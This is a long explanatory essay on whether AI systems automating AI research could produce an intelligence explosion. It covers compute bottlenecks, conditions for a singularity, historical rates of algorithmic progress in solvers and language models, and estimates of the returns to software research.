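AI researchers need to test their ideas, so if the number of computers is fixed, a vast population of researchers may be left waiting to run experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds the computing power used for experiments to Jones's equation as a second input, alongside thinking. The threshold then depends on how easily computing power and thinking can replace each other.

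| How well thinking replaces experiments | Condition for an explosion | With λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well (elasticity above 1) | β below λ | β below 0.6 |
| Moderately (elasticity exactly 1) | β below (1 − γ)λ | β below 0.3 if γ = 0.5 |
| Poorly (elasticity below 1) | β below 0 | β below 0 |

Here γ is the weight of computing power in research. With γ at 0.5, the example with β = 0.5 no longer explodes, even though its r of 1.2 seemed high enough.

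The condition in the last row is far stricter. When thinking is a poor replacement for experiments, the supply of experiments limits total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The factor A^λ, through which better AI speeds up research, stops growing, and the growth rate can keep rising only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. But then a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu reasonably consider implausible.

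A bottleneck that rules out an explosion can still allow a large one-off acceleration. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equal and have equal weight, and λ is 0.6. If the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double total research effort, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If the elasticity is 0.8, it can raise research effort up to 16-fold and make progress more than five times as fast.

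Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, researchers can run twice as many experiments that train such models on the same computers. If this held for all the experiments that matter, both inputs would grow in proportion to A and the condition would again be β < λ.

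This reply fails in Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model, where the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models. A better algorithm makes the experiments and the largest models more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments that researchers can run on fixed hardware stays the same.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Using smaller experiments raises the ceiling on research effort, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a constant factor of a thousand doesn't change the threshold. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, with each generation learning from smaller experiments than the last. They might manage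 this for a while, since more careful design and fewer bugs would make each experiment more informative, but the record of human researchers doesn't show how far this can go. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity also correspond to different rows of the table.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

All the conditions so far come from equations that raise A to a power. In such equations, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from the form of the equations and is not true of feedback in general.

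He replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function, f(A), which gives the speed of progress at each level of A. Going from A to a slightly higher level takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these times, or in the notation of calculus

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

A singularity occurs if this total is finite. It is finite for f(A) = A^1.1 but infinite for f(A) = A. The function f(A) = A log A grows faster than A but more slowly than A raised to any power above 1. With this function, the growth rate rises without limit, but the total time is still infinite.

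The difference is easiest to see by counting digits. In the table, A starts at 10 in each of three equations with the same initial growth rate. Each entry is the time A takes to reach the level at the top of its column, in units of the time that exponential growth takes to go from 10 to 100.

| Speed of progress | 100 | 10 billion | 1 followed by 100 zeros | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 1 | 9 | 99 | never |
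| A log A | 0.69 | 2.3 | 4.6 | never |
| A (log A)² | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

Exponential growth adds digits at a constant rate. If A grows at the rate A log A, the number of digits grows exponentially, so A follows a double exponential. If A grows at the rate A (log A)², the number of digits follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at time 1.

In Ord's example of how A log A might arise, A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of A because they pick up ideas from one another. Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge. But Ord admits that the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that the process could easily leave it if ideas became even slightly harder to find or researchers duplicated a little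 of each other's work. This kind of growth would be of little practical interest if feedback worked continuously.

### The time each round takes

Feedback in AI research comes in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and accounting for it greatly changes the conditions for a singularity.

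Suppose a system of level A adds A² to its level in each round, and each round takes a year. If it starts at 2, its level at the end of each of the first four years is 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with t in years and the same starting level, A becomes infinite after six months. With yearly rounds, the level never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any rule that gives finite gains, as long as the rounds can't become shorter than some minimum length.

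A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that, when progress comes in rounds, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

A singularity requires both that the rounds of self-improvement take a finite total time and that their gains add up without limit. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their total length is infinite, although the first million take only about 14 years. This loop never reaches a singularity, however large the gain per round. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the total is about 101 years. A singularity then occurs even if the nth round adds only 1/n to the level of the AI, because these shrinking gains still have an infinite sum. The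 first loop could still have far more dramatic practical effects, since with large enough gains per round it might pass any level that matters within a few years.

Solomonoff's 1985 model satisfies both conditions, since each round doubles the speed and the rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in 1999 and 2003 that the gains in speed need not be exponential for the total time to be finite. If the machines of the nth generation are n² times as fast as the first, all the rounds together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. If they are only n times as fast, the total is infinite. The boundary between finite and infinite totals lies just above n, at factors such as n log n.

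Like Solomonoff's model, Moravec's leaves out rising difficulty. If the nth generation took n times as much work to design as the first, machines n² times as fast would shorten the nth round only to 1/n of the first round's length, which isn't enough to meet Moravec's threshold. The threshold therefore applies to speed divided by the work required, as one would expect from the ratio of x to y.

A shrinking doubling time doesn't imply a shrinking generation time, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI system's level goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four rounds of a year each. The first year contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5. Solomonoff's doubling times also halve, but they do so with every doubling rather than every year, so only his add up to a finite time.

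Burtsev's model also includes a delay. With a fixed development cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however much research the company does. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an early advantage grows by at most half every six months. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

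### When the rounds stop getting shorter

Forethought argues that the time needed to train new systems would delay an intelligence explosion more than prevent it, because developers can use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could make each run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective computing power.

Ord accepts that generation times can fall a long way but thinks it highly unlikely that they can approach zero. The loops that improve AI vary widely in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades, while finding a better way to train models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and instructions) in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research,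 and Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

A minimum generation time prevents a singularity, but it can still allow growth that is explosive by any ordinary standard. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes 12 months, each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, and every round improves the AI by 25 per cent. Without a minimum, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the AI completes 33 rounds in ten years and ends up almost 1,600 times better than it started. From then on it improves about 15-fold every year, compared with 25 per cent in the first year.

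Ord expects the curve to pass through several phases in such a case. At first it is exponential, at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the AI approaches a ceiling and the curve becomes S-shaped. The second exponential phase requires each round to keep improving AI by a constant percentage. If each round added only a constant amount, growth would become linear.

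The ceiling needn't be close to the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several lower ones, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do with a given amount of computing power, and skills for which there isn't enough training data. Burtsev models such a limit as a point at which further progress becomes infinitely hard. In his reference scenario, difficulty is twice its starting value halfway to the limit and five times its starting value four fifths of the way there. If the strength of the feedback stayed constant, a loop that started with a reproduction number of 2.5 would see that number fall below 1 after 60 per cent of the distance. A new scientific idea could move the limit further away, so a loop might accelerate, slow down and accelerate again.

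### What returns over a finite stretch can show

Whether a curve has a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves as A goes to infinity. Ord's integral adds up the time spent at every level of A from the present one to infinity, and there is a singularity if the total is finite. Replacing f(A) with a different positive function over a finite range, say between the present level and a thousand times that level, changes the total by a finite number of years, so it cannot change whether the total is finite.

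Ord concludes that returns measured over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the form of f. Suppose researchers measure p at 1.1 while software improves a thousandfold, but good ideas then become scarcer and p falls permanently to 0.9. There is no singularity, although r was above 1 in every measurement. Now suppose p is 0.88 over the same range, but a new approach to AI then raises it permanently to 1.1. If feedback is continuous, there is a singularity, although every measurement implied a fizzle.

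Even if the process never changes in character, measurements may not show whether the growth curve is a hyperbola or a double exponential. For f(A) = A log A, which gives a double exponential, the local value of p is 1 + 1/log A, using natural logarithms. When A is about 22,000, p is 1.1, the same value as in the explosive example with β = 0.5. After ten more doublings, it has fallen only to 1.06. Distinguishing the two curves would require measuring p to within a few hundredths over a thousandfold improvement, and then assuming that the pattern continued.

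A finite measurement can settle whether there will be a singularity if we make a suitable assumption about f. If p is constant forever, as it is when λ and β never change, one accurate estimate of p is enough. We can also assume less. A continuous process must have a singularity if p never falls below some fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.01, and can't have one if p never rises above 1. If p stays above 1 but drifts towards it, as with A log A, the process may not have one. When progress comes in rounds, we also need an assumption about how quickly the rounds get shorter.

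Forethought gives several reasons for treating r as roughly constant. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by some percentage. In many industries, including the production of solar panels and transistors, costs have fallen by a similar percentage with each doubling of cumulative output, sometimes over several orders of magnitude. These are reasons to expect a power law over a long range, but Forethought expects r to fall eventually to zero as software approaches physical limits. It also considers the form of the equation one of the likelier sources of a mistake that would overturn its analysis.

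A minimum generation time is the best supported of these assumptions, because running an experiment and training a system always take some time. If there is a minimum, a literal singularity is impossible whatever value of r researchers measure. They can reasonably hope to learn how long an acceleration would last and how fast it would become.

For that purpose, local measurements are more useful than Ord's result might suggest, because the next few doublings lie close to those researchers have already measured. If p stayed at 1.1 for ten more doublings and the rounds could keep pace, software would improve about a thousandfold and its doubling time would halve, even if the curve later bent. Ord counts a p above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as limited evidence against one, and he recommends also tracking how p changes and how far generation times fall.

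## How much faster has software become at solving the same problems?

Any estimate of the returns to software research needs a record of how fast software has improved. The longest records come from problems that computer scientists have worked on for decades. When an old program and a new one run on the same computer and solve the same problem, any reduction in running time is a gain in algorithmic efficiency.

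Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records for logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, industrial planning and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much improvement as better hardware, but the pace varied widely. Programs for one kind of logic problem needed about 19 per cent less time each year, which makes them about eight times as fast after a decade. Those for one kind of planning problem doubled in speed every year, or about a thousandfold over a decade.

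Part of this gap may come from how people choose their examples. Grace points out that the planning problem attracted attention because programs had become so much better at it. She trusts competitions more than histories written after the fact. According to one report she quotes, algorithms brought a ten-millionfold gain in simulating certain magnetic systems between 1970 and 1995, compared with a thousandfold gain from hardware. The report was apparently meant to win support for large simulations.

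### Old solvers on new computers

Grace's logic problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Given a formula whose variables can each be true or false, a SAT solver has to find values that make the formula true or prove that none exist. With n variables there are 2^n combinations, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

Grace used results from the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, in which many solvers attempt the same problems. For 189 problems that came up in two consecutive competitions, the best time fell by 35 per cent over two years on average, although a few problems took longer than before. Times fell faster on harder problems, by 24 per cent a year for those that first took more than 100 seconds, compared with 9 per cent for those that first took less than a second. Chance probably explains part of this difference, because a problem that happened to take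 unusually long the first time would tend to take less time the second time even if no solver had improved.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared software and hardware directly. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three dating from 2016 to 2019 on both a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved.

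| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new computer. The two combinations tie at 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

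New hardware and new software together solved 138 more problems, far more than the sum of their separate gains, which were 27 for hardware and 41 for software. Solvers also differed widely in how much they gained from the new hardware. The oldest, Grasp, solved only three more problems with two decades of better hardware (76 instead of 73). MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where both of the other new solvers did better. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it to modern machines. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore depend on modern hardware.

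The experiment doesn't measure the gain from an earlier advance, learning from contradictions, because all six solvers already do this. The leading solvers of the early 1990s searched through possible values and backtracked whenever they reached a contradiction. Solvers that learn also record why each contradiction arose, which helps them avoid repeating it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote versions of both methods in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, his backtracking solver solved 4 of the 200 problems, or 45 if another program simplified them first. His learning solver solved 98. Since learning was introduced, developers have added other improvements, such as simplifying a problem during the search and deleting records that don't help.

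The choice of problems also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver solved almost every problem in it in under a second. They also rejected recent competition problems, some of which were too large to run on the old computer. They compared the two generations on problems between these extremes, and they warn that the result might not hold for other collections.

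### Planning problems

Mathematical programming means finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries. In a linear program, the costs and limits are all simple sums. A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities, such as the number of lorries, to be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder.

In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from the start of the century with those of 2020.

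| | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | about 20 times | about 9 times | about 180 times |
| Mixed-integer programs | about 20 times | about 50 times | about 1,000 times |

The gains varied widely between problems. In an abstract for a talk on the study, Koch (2022) adds that the averages considerably underestimate the progress in algorithms. New solvers finish many problems within seconds that the old ones cannot finish in any reasonable time. Nobody can calculate a speed-up for a problem the old solver never finishes, so the most impressive improvements are the hardest to measure. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain on mixed-integer programs since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch's average is at the bottom of that range.

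*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on such solvers, cites a far higher, older estimate of a 780,000-fold gain from algorithms alone between 1991 and 2015. That is about 76 per cent a year, whereas a fiftyfold gain between 2001 and 2020 is a little over 20 per cent a year. Even if the whole fiftyfold gain came before 2015, the different periods could explain the gap only if algorithms improved about 2.6-fold every year from 1991 to 2001. They may have done so, but the choice of test problems probably matters too.

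The interests of the people doing the measuring may also affect the results. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a 21-year record in which linear programming improved faster than Moore's law. The chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, designed the benchmark and analysed the results, and he had a reason to show large gains. But the benchmark also had a time limit, so older solvers that ran past it looked faster than they were.

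### Most algorithms are not like SAT solvers

SAT and mathematical programming are commercially useful problems with large research communities. To get a broader picture, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the methods that solve the same problem exactly. They counted a new method as an improvement only if, in the worst case, its number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

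Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time method with a far faster one. The results depend heavily on problem size.

| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6 per cent | 18 per cent |
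| 1 million | 15 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 1 billion | 28 per cent | 43 per cent |

A claim that software has become some number of times faster is incomplete without the size of the problem, because the same improvement can produce very different gains at different sizes. Searching 100 records one at a time may take 100 steps, while a method that rules out half of the remaining records at each step needs about 7, a gain of roughly 15 times. With 100 million records, the second method needs about 27 steps, and the gain is almost 4 million times. Sherry and Thompson report the same gains at these two sizes for one family of search algorithms.

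Progress in most families also came in large, rare jumps. For example, one problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the first method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to n², then n log n, and finally n. For a list of a million numbers, that cut the number of steps by a factor of about a trillion. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because a program has to read every number at least once.

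Progress has slowed across all the families. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34 per cent of those already known, and both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that many algorithms may already be mathematically optimal, that the easy discoveries may be gone, or that researchers may have moved on to approximate methods. Only the second explanation is fishing out in the usual sense. The first is different because no amount of research can improve an algorithm that is already optimal.

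Sherry and Thompson's survey also leaves out much of the progress that matters in practice. It counts replacing one exponential method with another as no gain, because large problems remain impossible. By this standard, modern SAT solvers would have made no progress, since they can still take exponential time in the worst case. Yet Fichte and colleagues found that they solved many more of the problems people actually had. The survey measures what an algorithm guarantees. Performance on typical problems, which the competitions measure, is a closer comparison for AI research because developers rarely need a guarantee that a training method works on every possible dataset.

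### How fast language models have become more efficient

Researchers have to measure progress in language models by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much computation it takes to reach it, because the models don't produce provably best answers. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Tadepalli's comparison of such estimates gives their result as a halving of the necessary training computation every 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold gain each year. The common claim that language models become about three times as efficient each year comes from this estimate.

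Later estimates range from far lower to far higher. The table shows those that Tadepalli compares, converted into gains per year.

| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Part of the training gain that doesn't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09 times | none |
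| Computation to run a language model at a fixed science score, 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Raw price of running a language model at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times | (varies by test and score) |

The lowest figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in 2025. They retrained old types of model with and without individual innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. This accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. But a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help larger models more, leaving a factor of only about 2.6 over the eleven years that would have helped small models just as much.

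A new training method's advantage can grow with computing power, just as a better search method's advantage grows between 100 records and 100 million. If the advantage grows with the square root of computing power, then a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power makes it a hundred times larger, without any new discovery. A record of efficiency at the frontier would include this increase as algorithmic progress. In a software intelligence explosion hardware is fixed, so this source of gains would mostly disappear, and past rates might overstate what AI researchers could achieve through software alone. The size of the correction is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from small experiments to frontier models.

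Tadepalli prefers estimates of the computation needed to run a model over estimates for training, because the computation needed to run an AI researcher determines how many of them a given stock of computers can support. His main source is *The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues. They took the falling prices of models that anyone can download and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, about 1.3-fold a year. The remaining gain was 3.2-fold a year for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. This is close to the estimates for training, but it covers only about a year and a half and few models, and it depends strongly on the chosen score.

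Raw prices have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year in data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in how companies set prices. Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, for example by training a small model for much longer than would otherwise be sensible. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training reduces the computation needed to run a model about tenfold. This trade can lower prices even if the company has not discovered a better algorithm.

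Developers can also make a model cheaper through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can be very effective for matching performance that another model has already reached, but it can't reach a new level in the same way, because there is no better model to copy. Measuring how much cheaper it has become to match last year's best score therefore gives a faster rate of improvement than developers achieve at the frontier. The frontier rate is more relevant to whether AI can overcome rising difficulty.

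*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, combines results from many tests into one scale of capability and divides growth on that scale between software and computing power. In the figures Tadepalli quotes, software contributed 0.30 units a year and computing power 0.27. If training computation grew 4.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes elsewhere, and capability rises with its logarithm, then each year software raised capability as much as a further fivefold increase in computation would have. That rate would be faster than the 2024 estimate but within its interval.

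Tadepalli combines the first four rows of the table into a central estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He gives half the weight to running costs and divides the rest equally among the other three. Those weights are a judgement, and leaving out the scale-independent estimate raises the result to about 3-fold a year. For frontier models, a gain of 2-fold to 4-fold a year seems a reasonable reading of this evidence, but the rate on fixed hardware could be well below that. None of these rates alone is an estimate of r, which also depends on how fast research effort was growing.

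### What a speed-up buys on harder problems

A faster program can solve larger problems, but how much larger depends on how quickly the computation grows with problem size, as with Naam's square law. The table converts a few of the gains above into increases in problem size, assuming the available time stays the same.

| Steps needed for size n | 3-fold gain | 1,000-fold gain | 780,000-fold gain |
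|---|---|---|---|
| n | 3 times larger | 1,000 times larger | 780,000 times larger |
| n² | 1.7 times larger | 32 times larger | 883 times larger |
| n⁷ | 1.2 times larger | 2.7 times larger | 6.9 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 1.6 units more | 10 units more | 19.6 units more |

The n⁷ entries are the seventh root of the gain, and the 2ⁿ entries are the number of times the gain can be halved before it reaches 1. A full millionfold gain therefore multiplies the size by about 7 for n⁷ and adds about 20 units for 2ⁿ. Which is better depends on the starting size. Adding 20 units is a 50 per cent increase for a program that could handle 40, but only 2 per cent for one that could handle 1,000.

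If efficiency doubles every year and each extra unit of problem size doubles the work, the largest solvable problem grows by only one unit a year. As in chess, exponential progress produces a linear gain. Factoring large numbers has followed something like this pattern. In the records Grace collected, the largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. The computer time spent on each record rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990.

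Yet factoring also shows why the table can be too pessimistic. The simplest method is to try every possible divisor up to the square root. Going from 20 digits to 222 would then multiply the work by 10¹⁰¹, more than any improvement in hardware could offset. Researchers reached 222 digits by finding methods that need less additional work as the number of digits grows. In the table, an improvement divides the work by the same factor at every problem size, but the best discoveries divide it by a larger factor on larger problems.

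Speedups measured on a fixed set of problems cannot always distinguish between running each step faster and needing fewer steps as problems grow. Suppose a solver needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and researchers test it on problems of size 20. One team makes every step 1,024 times faster. Another finds a method that needs only 2^(n/2) steps. Both new solvers are 1,024 times faster on the test problems. But if the original solver could handle problems of up to size 40 in the time available, the first team's solver can handle size 50 and the second team's can handle size 80.

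Researchers would have to measure the gain at several problem sizes to tell whether it grows with size. The existing evidence is somewhat encouraging for those who expect AI to overcome rising difficulty. Performance improved faster on Grace's harder SAT problems than on the easy ones, Sherry and Thompson found larger gains on larger problems, and most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured grow with scale. If this pattern holds, a speed-up measured on easy problems understates the gain on harder ones.

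But all these comparisons involve problems that someone eventually solved. Grace's averages leave out problems on which every solver ran out of time, and Sherry and Thompson found almost no progress in nearly half of the algorithm families they studied. Nobody knows whether the next problem in AI research will resemble factoring, where new methods kept making it possible to factor larger numbers, or a problem whose best algorithm researchers have already found.

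Language models add a further difficulty because the tasks people give them have no agreed size n. A threefold gain in efficiency means that a developer can reach last year's score with a third of the computation. Researchers can't infer from that gain how much harder a task the model could complete with as much computation as last year. It might complete a task three times as long, or one only slightly longer. It might not complete any harder task if it lacks an ability that extra computation doesn't supply. Researchers can find out only by testing models on tasks of increasing difficulty.

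## Is AI research getting harder faster than AI speeds it up?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that research productivity, which is a field's rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it, was falling in a wide range of fields. Chan, Winter and colleagues give computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Each of these fields needed many more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

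Computer chips show that falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an intelligence explosion. The eighteenfold rise in research effort on chips between 1971 and 2014 was a little over four doublings, but it produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors. That puts the returns to research, r, at about 5. Forethought estimates that r was about 7 for computer hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that both figures may be somewhat too high. The value of r for AI software matters much more because AI systems, unlike chips, increasingly do research.

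### Estimating the returns to AI research

When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Suppose the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls to a third every year. Efficiency then triples every year, which is about 1.58 doublings, so r is about 1.58 if the number of researchers doubles every year and 1 if it triples.

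Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report, combined evidence from several fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then chose a range for r in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates an explosion under many assumptions. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measured research input by the number of published papers. Tadepalli's estimate, published in October 2026, is based mainly on the cost of running language models.

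| Estimate by | Field or method | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Judgement from several fields | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, compared with papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, compared with papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
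| Tadepalli | Language models, compared with company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges are of different kinds. Ho and Whitfill give 90 per cent credible intervals, while Tadepalli calculated the 95 per cent interval for chess from a reported standard error. Davidson and Houlden's range is an input to their simulation, and Eth and Davidson's is a judgement. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1.

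Eth and Davidson's range shows how much such figures depend on judgement. They start from estimates by Epoch AI, including 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning to play video games from limited data, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for SAT solvers. For algorithms in general, they divide a median improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives 4, which they say should be treated with especially great caution.

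They then argue that these figures miss some kinds of progress. Better prompts and scaffolds multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again. Neither factor was measured. They also lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, a range with a geometric mean of 1, to allow for hardware staying fixed during a software intelligence explosion.

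If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, AI progress could accelerate sharply. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. This requires r to stay that high and no other bottleneck to appear. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching effective limits, which would leave room for such an acceleration, but nobody has measured r over most of that range.

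### Who counts as a researcher?

Nobody has a complete count of the effort that goes into AI research, so every estimate uses a substitute. Ho and Whitfill give an example of how a substitute can go wrong. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip over parts of a network and owed much to computer vision research. A count of language papers therefore misses some of the work that improved language models, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant research.

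Counting only a company's own staff leaves out academic research, which the company can use for free. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r. They also acknowledge that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful because they may not work on very large models.

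The answer can change completely depending on how research input is measured. The next table shows the low, central and high values in Tadepalli's range for efficiency growth, divided by each of three input measures he reports.

| Efficiency gain per year | Frontier company staff (2.4-fold a year) | Staff plus computing power for experiments (3.2-fold a year) | Research and engineering staff across the sector (1.23-fold a year) |
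|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 7.5-fold | 2.3 | 1.8 | 9.8 |

Tadepalli uses frontier company staff for his main estimate, which is reasonable because they work directly on the models whose efficiency he measures. A sceptic could equally choose the second column, since researchers also need computers, and someone expecting an explosion could choose the third. With the central estimate of progress, these choices give values of r from 0.8 to 4.4.

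These values also may not apply to automated research, because the equation behind them came from studies of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would increase that number by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation has no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once. In reality, any number of researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

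### Separating researchers from their computers

AI companies have expanded their staff and computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, collects estimates that staff at frontier companies grow two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. Much of this computing power goes into research. By one estimate in the paper, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and other preparatory training, and 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

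If staff, computing power and efficiency all triple every year, total research input also triples, regardless of how much weight staff and computing power each have. The estimate of r is then 1, whether progress came entirely from researchers or mostly from experiments. These two cases look the same in the historical data, but they lead to very different futures once AI multiplies the number of researchers while the stock of computers stays fixed.

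In the middle case of Whitfill and Wu's condition, where thinking can moderately replace experiments, r must be multiplied by the share of research that doesn't depend on computing power. If r is 1, the result is 1 when none of the research depends on computing power, 0.5 when half of it does, and 0.33 when two thirds of it does.

Ho and Whitfill estimate the weight from how companies spend their money. A company that wants the most progress for its budget moves money between staff and computers until an extra dollar brings the same gain from either. The share it spends on computing power then reflects how much it thinks computing power contributes. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is between 59 and 75 per cent and use two thirds, which cuts each of their estimates of r to a third of its original value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and even the top of its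 range from 3.21 to 1.07.

This correction is too large if better software reduces the compute needed for every useful experiment, as Forethought hopes. If thinking is a poor replacement for experiments, the correction is too small, because even a very high r wouldn't help.

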